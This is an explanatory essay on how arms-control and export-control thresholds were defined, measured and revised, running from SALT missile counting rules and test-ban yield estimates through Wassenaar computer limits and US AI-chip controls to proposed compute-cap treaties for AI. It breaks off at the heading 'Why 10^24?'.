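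In April 1970, under pressure from Congress, the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, added a requirement for on-site inspections, which he expected Moscow to refuse. The proposal still allowed production, which suited the United States because it had already run a series of tests. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested a MIRV, offered a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and included no inspections. Each government offered to give up only what it needed less, and neither proposal was adopted.

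Kissinger told the Senate in June 1972 that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had "a significant advantage". That advantage was real but short-lived. From 1974 the Soviet Union added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles, which were larger than the American ones and could carry more. Some American officials had foreseen this. In June 1969 a member of Kissinger's own staff passed on a calculation that 400 of the big Soviet SS-9 missiles could eventually deliver 3,200 accurate warheads. The Soviet Union later replaced its SS-9s with 308 SS-18s carrying ten warheads each, for a total of 3,080.

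Kieninger calls the decision a self-defeating mistake, but he grants that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's freeze. The Soviet Union usually refused to stop while it was behind, and in 1969 it was behind in MIRVs. Other American forecasts erred in the opposite direction. Some intelligence projections put the Soviet Union at 14,000 land-based warheads by the mid-1980s, more than twice what it had in 1990.

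### What counts as a heavy missile

The negotiators of 1972 tried to stop the Soviet Union from putting bigger missiles in its smaller silos by banning the conversion of launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones such as the SS-9. But they could not agree on what "heavy" meant. On the day of signing, the American delegation said in a unilateral statement that it would treat any missile "significantly greater" in volume than the largest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet delegation had refused to agree to this definition, so it was not binding.

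A second rule barred each side from "significantly" increasing the dimensions of its silos, and both agreed that increases could not exceed 10 to 15 percent. That left open whether a silo could grow in both depth and diameter. Increasing the diameter alone by 15 percent adds 32 percent to the volume (1.15² ≈ 1.32), while increasing both by 15 percent adds 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). Engineers also found ways to use more of the space inside a silo. In some new Soviet designs, gas pushed the missile out before its engine lit, so less of the silo had to stay empty for the exhaust.

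The Soviet Union then replaced SS-11 missiles in their silos with the much larger SS-19, which carried up to six warheads. Critics in Washington called this a breach, or at least a trick. Moscow had a good legal answer, since it had openly declined to accept the American definition. A November 1975 paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library still lists the definition of a heavy missile among the unresolved issues, along with the verification of MIRVs.

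SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, settled both points. Under the treaty text and agreed interpretations in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, a silo's volume could grow by no more than 32 percent, the stricter reading of the old rule. A missile was heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light missile deployed on the day of signature. Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads, the mechanism that releases them and any decoys. The heaviest light missile was the SS-19, so a missile the Americans had hoped to keep out set the upper limit for light missiles.

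### SALT II and the attempt to limit quality

The new treaty set equal, nested ceilings. Under the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each side could have a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981. Of these, no more than 1,320 could be launchers of missiles with MIRVs or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Within that limit, no more than 1,200 could be MIRV launchers, and no more than 820 of those could be on land.

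To apply these ceilings, each side had to know which of the other's missiles had MIRVs, but satellites could not see under a nose cone. The negotiators solved this with counting rules. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. If a launcher had ever held such a missile, every launcher of that type counted too. At two Soviet bases, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, launchers for single-warhead missiles looked too much like the MIRV launchers nearby, so the treaty counted every launcher there as a MIRV launcher. The rules overstated what each side had, but both accepted this to avoid inspections.

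The negotiators banned a weapon when even a counting rule would not work. The Soviet SS-16 seemed to share many parts with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile outside the treaty, and the Americans expected to have trouble telling the two apart in the field. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16.

The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each existing type of ICBM at the most its owner had tested by 1 May 1979. The cap was ten for the SS-18, six for the SS-19 and seven for the American Minuteman III, although the United States had deployed the Minuteman III with only three and promised to stay at three. Because a country might rehearse releasing extra warheads without dropping them, the treaty counted each release manoeuvre in a test as a warhead, even if nothing was released.

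These limits would have slowed the growth in warheads but would not have ended it soon. A country with 820 land-based launchers and ten warheads on each could still have reached 8,200 warheads on land alone.

### The five percent rule

Each side could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, a light one with at most ten warheads. For this to mean anything, the treaty had to say how far an old missile could change before it became new. The answer was that a missile was new if it differed from every ICBM tested by 1 May 1979 in any of these respects:

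- the number of its stages
- the type of propellant, solid or liquid, in any stage
- its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than five percent

The measurements of the one permitted new missile type also could not change by more than five percent after its twenty-fifth test launch or its last launch before deployment, whichever came first.

Another country could hope to estimate everything on this list by watching tests. The list does not include accuracy, so a country could fit an old missile with a better guidance system and it would still count as the same missile under the treaty. The rule therefore slowed the replacement of missiles, but not the improvement in accuracy, which did most to endanger silos.

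Checking the five percent limit depended on telemetry, the radio signals that carry measurements such as acceleration and fuel use from a missile to engineers during a test. The other side could intercept these signals and work out the missile's weight and performance, but encryption hid much of this information. The negotiators allowed some encryption but agreed that neither side would deliberately deny telemetry, by encryption or otherwise, "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". Whether a signal could be encrypted therefore depended on whether the other side needed it to verify compliance. When the Americans later complained about encrypted tests, Soviet officials asked which signals they needed. The Americans refused to say because the answer would have revealed how much they could intercept.

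### The quarrel over the SS-25

SALT II never entered into force. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote. Each government then said it would keep to the treaty as long as the other did, and the main test of the five percent rule came under this informal arrangement.

The Soviet Union declared the SS-24, a ten-warhead missile, as its one new type. In 1983 it also began testing the SS-25, a single-warhead missile carried on a large truck. The Soviet government said the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, a solid-fuel missile from the 1960s, and therefore not a new type.

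The Reagan administration replied that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by far more than five percent, which made the missile a forbidden second new type. It also argued that even if the SS-25 was an existing type, the Soviet Union had broken another rule in the treaty by testing it. That rule required an existing type with a single warhead and a device for aiming it to carry a warhead weighing at least half of the throw-weight, so that nobody could test a missile with one small warhead and later add more. By American measurements, the SS-25's warhead was too light.

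Moscow rejected both charges and said that the Americans had the SS-13's throw-weight wrong. This was hard to disprove in public because the treaty listed how many warheads each type of missile had carried in tests, but not how much each type weighed. The Soviet Union had first tested the SS-13, which served as the baseline, in the 1960s, long before the treaty gave anyone a right to its telemetry, and Soviet engineers were encrypting much of the data from the new missile. The American case looks stronger, since poor data would be unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one Washington alleged. But the five percent limit required more precision than either side could demonstrate to the other.

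It was also an odd missile to quarrel over, because a mobile missile with one warhead is difficult to destroy and a poor weapon for a first strike. Many American strategists wanted one like it, and the United States was planning two new missiles, the ten-warhead MX and a small single-warhead one called Midgetman. The five percent rule did not distinguish changes that made a force safer from those that made it more dangerous.

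In May 1986, after three reports to Congress on Soviet violations, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. He still promised "the utmost restraint," according to the official narrative reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. That November, the United States slightly exceeded the 1,320 ceiling by fitting one more bomber with cruise missiles. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 in any case.

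### A fixed limit that nobody could measure

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, set a simpler qualitative limit. It prohibited both countries from testing nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and this threshold never changed. Its precise level had little to do with science. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a Soviet negotiator recalls that the delegations left the number to their leaders, and that he had expected something like 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

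Arguments about inspectors had helped prevent a complete test ban in 1963, and the 1974 treaty again provided for no inspectors. Each side would judge the size of the other's explosions from the seismic waves they produced. Seismologists relate magnitude to yield with the formula *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*, where *m* is the recorded magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *b* is about 0.75. The value of *a* depends on the rock. The Americans knew it for their own site in Nevada, but the ground beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is colder and harder and carries the waves better, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there. An analyst who sets *a* too low by 0.3 overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons appears to be one of 375.

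The charge that Moscow was cheating rested largely on such estimates. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that Soviet violations and the lack of guaranteed verification had made the treaty a symbol of bad arms control. Many seismologists thought the U.S. government had not corrected enough for the rock. But even they could not give an exact yield for any one test, and an article in *Science*, *Test ban compliance*, reported the argument that remote methods were too inaccurate to verify the limit. The Reagan administration refused to ratify the treaty on these grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and in 1987 began negotiating new verification rules.

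The Americans wanted to measure yields with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens gives the yield. This method does not depend on how well the rock carries waves to stations thousands of kilometres away, but it requires foreigners at the test site. According to a document on verification at the Federation of American Scientists, the United States insisted on using it for every Soviet test above 50 kilotons.

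The United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions at close range, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Seismologists could then compare the yield measured on site with the waves recorded far away, and calculate how the two were related at the Soviet site instead of arguing about it. The new rules combined close-range measurement with seismic monitoring and an exchange of data, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with leading to ratification on 11 December 1990.

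By then the dispute was mostly over, and the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October. After agreeing on a limit, the two governments had taken sixteen years to agree on how to measure tests against it, although both had said throughout that they were complying. The limit had also weakened over those years, because designers could test a larger weapon at reduced yield and more accurate missiles needed smaller warheads.

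### From launchers to warheads

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, or START I, finally limited warheads directly, allowing each side up to 6,000 on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Warheads were still counted by missile type. Each existing missile counted as carrying a number of warheads the two sides had set in advance, and a new type generally counted as carrying the most warheads its owner had tested on it.

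For some new missiles, including those with a single warhead, the drafters set a minimum warhead count: 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead, rounded down. A new missile with a throw-weight of 900 kilograms and a warhead of 80 kilograms would count as carrying at least four (360 ÷ 80 = 4.5), even if its owner had only ever tested it with one. This guarded against later erosion of the limit by counting spare capacity as soon as a country built the missile.

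START I also dealt with the weaknesses that the SS-25 had exposed. The two sides exchanged throw-weight figures for every missile type, and with narrow exceptions they agreed to broadcast telemetry unencrypted and hand over the recordings. Inspectors could visit bases and look at missiles, which the Soviet Union had refused to allow for decades. Its decision to accept inspections under Mikhail Gorbachev probably improved verification more than any advance in satellites did.

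The next agreement, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, required each side to reduce to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads but had no inspections of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011) says it relied on the monitoring in START I, which was due to expire in 2009. New START, signed in 2010, restored inspections and lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also replaced the assumed warhead counts for missiles with actual ones. Each side declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the other could pick a missile and check. Only bombers were still counted by a fixed rule, as one warhead each.

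None of this is in force now. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

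In the autumn, officials spoke more favorably about arms control. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. In November the American ambassador to NATO said a new treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). The same month Putin, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks but set no numbers, as Blinova (2026) reported for another state outlet in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*. Many American and Russian missiles carry fewer warheads than they have room for, so either country could add hundreds without building new launchers.

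## How do export-control lists keep their thresholds current?

The figures in the Wassenaar lists are moving thresholds, because members began revising the lists yearly after the first ones appeared in 1996. People often take them for fixed ceilings because the entries name exact values, such as the power of a laser in watts or the energy a battery holds per kilogram. The lists restrict only transfers, whereas the naval and nuclear treaties limited what a country could possess. A member may build as many fast computers as it likes, but it agrees to control their export. A country outside the arrangement, such as China, breaks no rule by building its own.

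The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the committee through which Western governments kept technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. CoCom members could block one another's sales. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, that Wassenaar members have no such power. Each member decides on its own licences and can sell what another has just refused to sell.

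A year's revision usually loosens some controls and tightens others. *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), a notice from the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, adopted most of the 2021 changes. It removed controls on technical data for four manufacturing processes that makers of golf clubs and cars now used routinely, and on a type of fluid that countries outside the arrangement had learned to produce. Members also add new technologies to the list. According to the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), they added the blank masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips.

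### Thirty years of computer limits

In 1992 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer rated above 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. An Intel 386, a common desktop processor of the late 1980s, scored about 6.

The score came from a formula called composite theoretical performance, which estimated how many operations a machine could carry out if all its processors ran at full speed. An exporter could calculate the score from the machine's design without running any tests. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), regulators wanted a formula that was easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and that produced a single number. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, pointed out that the score measured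 raw speed, not how well a given machine would run a given program.

The table shows the main increases in the threshold above which American companies needed a licence to sell to countries such as China and Russia. In 2006 the unit changed to weighted teraflops (WT), which are calculated with a newer formula.

| Year of US change | New limit |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
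| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 WT |
| 2011 | 1.5 WT |
| 2012 | 3 WT |
| 2014 | 8 WT |
| 2016 | 12.5 WT |
| 2017 | 16 WT |
| 2018 | 29 WT |
| 2023 | 70 WT |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years under the old formula, doubling about once a year. Under the new formula, it rose 93-fold in seventeen years, doubling about every two and a half years.

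Officials raised the limit mainly because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the 1992 licensing threshold. Unlike a tonnage limit, which grew weaker with age, an export limit that nobody updates covers more and more ordinary goods, including office equipment. Exporters then have good reason to ask for a higher limit, and they usually get one.

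The other reason was that a buyer who could not import a supercomputer could link many small machines, each below the limit, into a cluster that ran as one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. It includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the countries then subject to the limit. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines.

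### What the auditors said

A 1998 law required the president to justify to Congress each increase in the control threshold for high-performance computers. The justification had to cover whether other countries already offered such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO reviewed the justifications and found them inadequate in *Export Controls* (2001) and again, after the formula changed, in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

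The most detailed audit, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), examined the increase in the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration had told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and had named ten companies as suppliers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making them. The prediction had come from the computer industry, whose lobby group had asked for the increase. Little trade was at stake, also, since in 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 applications to export computers at or above the old limit and approved 15 of them.

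The president's report barely addressed military uses, although computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. A 2001 study from the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had concluded that as little as 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials told the auditors that the new level was determined by the market and by what the administration thought it could control, not by military applications.

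GAO said in 2000 that clusters had made the controls ineffective, and in 2002 it objected when the government relaxed them. These positions are consistent if clusters are a poor substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, its users had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 also found that clusters did not match stand-alone machines. The State Department disagreed, saying that clustering had made it impossible to control these computers effectively.

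GAO's argument is stronger for 2002. A control that forces a weapons laboratory to use an awkward, unreliable machine still slows it down, and raising the threshold removed that obstacle before the market had made it pointless. But the State Department was right about the trend, since clusters were getting better and cheaper every year.

The limit passed 10,000 MTOPS for all buyers in 2000 and was 190,000 two years later. If the Energy Department's study was right, by then the threshold no longer protected against the use that worried the researchers. It still served a different aim, controlling the very fastest machines.

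Checking on the machines after export was also difficult. American licences often specified where the buyer would keep a computer and what they would use it for. China allowed no visits to check until 1998, and after that it decided when they took place. By January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding, though some were for computers too old to still need a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe two cases in which computers reached military laboratories anyway. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese army research institute, which returned it that November. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for its nuclear weapons centre at Sarov after the United States had refused several export licences. The United States wanted them back, but after two years of negotiation Russia agreed only to move them to a commercial computing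 centre in the same town.

### A new way of counting

By the early 2000s neither industry nor government considered MTOPS a valid measure. The formula counted short, simple operations that chip designers had added to cheap processors to handle sound and video, so it overstated the scientific power of those chips by up to a factor of two. It also understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and which the US government considered more important for national security. Some exporters needed a manufacturer's confidential design details to calculate the score, and experts could still disagree about the result.

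In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), and the other Wassenaar members accepted it unanimously. It counts only additions and multiplications on long numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here *R* is how many trillion such operations a processor can perform per second, and *W* is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The weights roughly reflect how much of its theoretical speed each kind of processor achieves on real problems.

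The members left most clusters out of the controls. If the machines are linked by an ordinary commercial network such as Ethernet, the exporter counts only the fastest one. If the manufacturer designed a special network to make the processors work together, the exporter counts all the processors. The agency's guide gives examples using a processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and performs two operations per cycle. Each processor scores 0.3 × 0.0052, or 0.00156 WT. A Cray supercomputer that joins 1,024 of them through its own network scores about 1.6 WT, more than twice the limit set in 2006. If the same number of processors is split among 256 servers linked by Ethernet, with four in each, the score is that of one server, about 0.006 WT.

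This was a sensible retreat, since officials could not stop anyone from buying small computers and network cables, but the threshold was no longer meant to limit how much computing power a country could assemble. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) says that the 0.75 WT level was set in light of the clusters China already had among the world's fastest computers.

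The new formula also gives a score of zero to any processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers, however fast it is. This gap became important later because developers train AI models mostly with shorter numbers, so the computer threshold was a poor guide to which chips were good for AI.

### One member can stop a change

Wassenaar decides by consensus, so any of its 42 members can block a revision at the annual meeting. When members agree, each government still has to write the change into its own regulations. The United States took eighteen months to adopt the computer limit that members had agreed on in December 2009, according to the Federal Register's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011), and fifteen months to adopt the one from December 2021. American law adds to the delay by requiring a report to Congress 60 days before a new computer limit takes effect.

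Members can revise a threshold less often if they set it well above what current machines reach. In 2021 the largest servers, with 32 processors, were close to the limit of 29 WT and would probably exceed it with the next generation of chips. The members therefore chose 70 WT, which they expected to last for a few years. Even so, a number is hard to keep current when it appears in many regulations. One American rule on reviewing licence applications used 500 MTOPS, and when the agency changed formulas in 2006 it admitted that it had repeatedly overlooked this figure while raising the others.

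A veto on raising an old threshold leaves exporters needing licences for increasingly ordinary goods, while a veto on adding a new technology lets companies go on selling it freely. Russia, a member, has made the second problem worse since its invasion of Ukraine. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Russian vetoes blocked several additions to the lists, and that a growing number of states and the European Union responded by adopting their own controls. In late 2024, *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime*, an article in the trade publication WorldECR, described talks about a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia. Members nevertheless updated the lists again in December 2025, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still names Russia as a member.

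A government that does not want to wait can act alone. In 1993 the United States relaxed its supercomputer controls without Japan, with which it had an agreement on such sales. Japan protested and relaxed its own controls by less. After the United States raised its threshold in 2002, American companies could sell machines of up to 190,000 MTOPS without a licence, while the other Wassenaar members' threshold was still 28,000. The difference gave American companies an advantage over foreign competitors, and State Department officials worried that it would make later agreements harder to reach. A government that tightens controls alone puts its own companies at a disadvantage unless its allies follow, a risk the United States accepted in 2022.

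### Chips built to the limit

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed its own controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China, outside Wassenaar. The rule measured processing power by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it worked on. This closed the gap in the computer formula, because short numbers now counted in proportion to their length. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, above the limit of 4,800.

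A chip needed a licence only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The drafters included this condition because training a large model requires many chips working together. Nvidia's A100 reached exactly 600. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection of 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, a version of its newer H100 with a similarly slowed connection. The H800 scored more than three times the processing limit but still didn't need a licence.

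A year later the government closed this route by dropping the connection speed from the test. Any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. The new rule also introduced performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have split one powerful processor into several smaller ones, each below the limit, and clustered them in a single package. The density limit applied to chips with scores as low as 1,600.

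Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score of 2,368 was just under 2,400, where a lower set of restrictions began for a chip of its density. The government had again left something out, since neither test measured how fast a chip could move data to and from its memory. By this measure the H20 was better than the H100. Memory speed matters greatly for inference, which means running a finished model as opposed to training one. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review* says that the H20 was well ahead of anything Chinese firms could mass-produce, particularly in its memory. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.)

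Nvidia designed to the limit, as navies had done with their treaty cruisers, but more easily, because redesigning a chip takes months and building a cruiser takes years. The United States could change its rule alone, however, while the naval powers needed a conference. A regulator can keep up with such evasion if it is willing to revise what it measures as well as the threshold, though each revision comes after buyers have received their chips. According to MeriTalk, a technology news site, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote in January 2026 that Nvidia engineers had helped the Chinese company DeepSeek reach the frontier of AI with H800s by adapting its software and algorithms to them.

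### What should the line follow?

In September 2022, just before that year's rule, the Biden administration announced a change in how it would set such limits. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States had been using a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A sliding scale allows exports of older chips as new ones appear, much as the computer limit rose with the market. Under the new approach the limit stays fixed, so the gap between what Americans can buy and what China can import grows with each generation.

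The case for a fixed threshold depends on what older technology can still do. If a chip from 2020 remains useful for training powerful models, its age is no reason to allow its export. The case against is partly commercial, because American companies cannot sell a growing share of their products in China. It is also strategic, because Chinese customers who cannot buy American chips have to buy Chinese ones, which gives Chinese manufacturers money and practice. Smuggling also becomes more profitable as the gap between the threshold and the best chips grows.

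The Trump administration moved back towards a sliding scale. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. The Hill reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, and linked the reversal to a deal over rare earths. A threshold set relative to Nvidia's best chip rises whenever Nvidia releases a better one. This threshold is easy to check because Nvidia publishes its specifications, but it depends on American progress and isn't adjusted for what China already has.

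In an August 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed a "rolling technical threshold" based on China's own chips. American companies could sell China chips that were at most slightly better than the best chip China could produce in commercial quantities. The Commerce Department would compare chips by processing power, performance density, connection speed and memory speed, and would update the threshold using a yearly assessment by the intelligence agencies. The limit would also apply to Chinese customers who rented American chips over the internet.

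Moolenaar reasons that a slightly better chip is enough to keep Chinese customers dependent on American hardware, while a much better one would help them compete with American AI companies. But a per-chip threshold alone would let China buy very large numbers of permitted chips, which he calls "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips" in the letter. He therefore also proposed capping China's total computing power, including the chips it makes itself, at 10 percent of America's. If the United States had 100 units and China had made 6, American companies could sell it 4 more. If the American total doubled to 200, they could sell it another 10.

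This would deal with clustering better than any of the earlier rules did, but the reference would be much harder to observe. Nobody has to publish how many good chips a Chinese factory makes. Even a chip's origin can be in doubt. Huawei's flagship chip had apparently been made in Taiwan and South Korea, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (December 2025). If officials had counted that chip as Chinese production, they would have set the threshold too high. American chipmakers would also gain by exaggerating how good Huawei's products were. If the agencies set the threshold too low, the permitted American chips would be worse than the Chinese ones and nobody would buy them, which would defeat the purpose of selling them.

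The 10 percent limit could restrain only American sales. If Chinese factories alone pushed the country past the limit, Washington could refuse further sales, but the rule wouldn't cover the chips those factories had already made. China was far from that point at the time. The letter cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies were deploying about 14 million.

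The administration did not adopt this plan. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing score. Under a January 2026 rule, officials were to review applications for such chips case by case, where before they had normally refused them. The rule covered chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Sales of each product to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. The licence requirement still began at a score of 4,800. A government can therefore loosen a control substantially without changing its threshold, by granting more licences.

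### A limit tied to the best open model

The Biden administration had tried another reference point in its "diffusion rule" of January 2025, shortly before it left office. The rule limited exports of AI chips to most of the world and, for the first time, required licences to export the weights of some AI models. Weights are the parameters that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

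The licence requirement applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but it exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The 10^26 figure was therefore only a minimum. If the best open-weight model was about as powerful as a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could export the weights of any weaker closed model without a licence, even if that model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

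The logic was the same as in the Wassenaar revisions, where members drop a product once other countries can make it. A licence achieves little when a foreign buyer can download something better. This version needed no annual meeting, and because the reference was public, officials would not have needed an intelligence assessment to find it. They would still have needed a way to decide which of two models was more powerful. The United States would also have given up control over how fast the limit rose, because any developer in any country, including China, could have raised it by publishing a stronger model.

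The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most companies had to start complying with it.

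## What would a fixed ceiling on AI be tied to?

Export-control limits on computers rose because ordinary machines kept exceeding them. A fixed ceiling on AI needs a reference that does not change as machines improve. Campaigners and legislators have proposed three: an amount of training compute, the level of the best AI on a particular date, and an ability that no AI may have.

### A number of operations

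In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations. Governments would also regulate systems trained with more than 10^21 operations, a thousandth as many, and developers of those systems would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. Miotti called both figures imperfect proxies and expected the parties to lower them, because better algorithms would let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. A conference in Geneva would review the figures at least once a year. The Wassenaar members, who also met every year, raised their computer limit.

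The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute a developer uses. This second ban covers the case in which the compute limit turns out to be too high.

Miotti would ban building, possessing or using any system above the line. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A government that adopted Miotti's text unchanged would have to withdraw all of them, including some whose weights were already publicly available.

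Scher and colleagues' draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the same ceiling but lets people keep using any existing model. A developer planning a run in the draft's monitored band, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, would first have to submit its training code, an estimate of the compute and its training data, which officials could examine under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. The technical body that administers the agreement could ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model's abilities looked worrying.

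The developer could use only training methods from an approved list. The list would consist of methods that existed before the agreement, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes limits on large training runs as a solid start, but not enough alone. The research that the draft would also restrict includes:

- better methods for training general-purpose models
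- methods for training across scattered computers outside monitored sites
- the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips

Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which scientists could do under monitoring, and prohibited research, which governments could not fund, teach or publish. Work on a single application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

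Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. The campaign group PauseAI has also suggested limiting the publication of training algorithms. It expects that without such limits, training a potentially superintelligent model will one day cost a few thousand dollars, and tracking chips will then no longer be enough.

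The drafts differ most on who may revise the number. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on superintelligence, is an earlier version of the MIRI text.

| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Supervision from | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^22 |
| Existing models above the line | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
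| Who revises the line | Yearly conference, later an agency | Council of 15 countries, by majority | Council of the US and China, each with a veto |

Under the earlier MIRI draft, the United States or China could be outvoted on the threshold. The later draft prevents that but makes the threshold harder to change. In both drafts, the director-general of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If someone published an algorithm that made 10^24 operations dangerous, the director-general could lower the threshold at once, but under the later draft either government could restore the old threshold thirty days later by withholding its consent.

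### Why 10^24?

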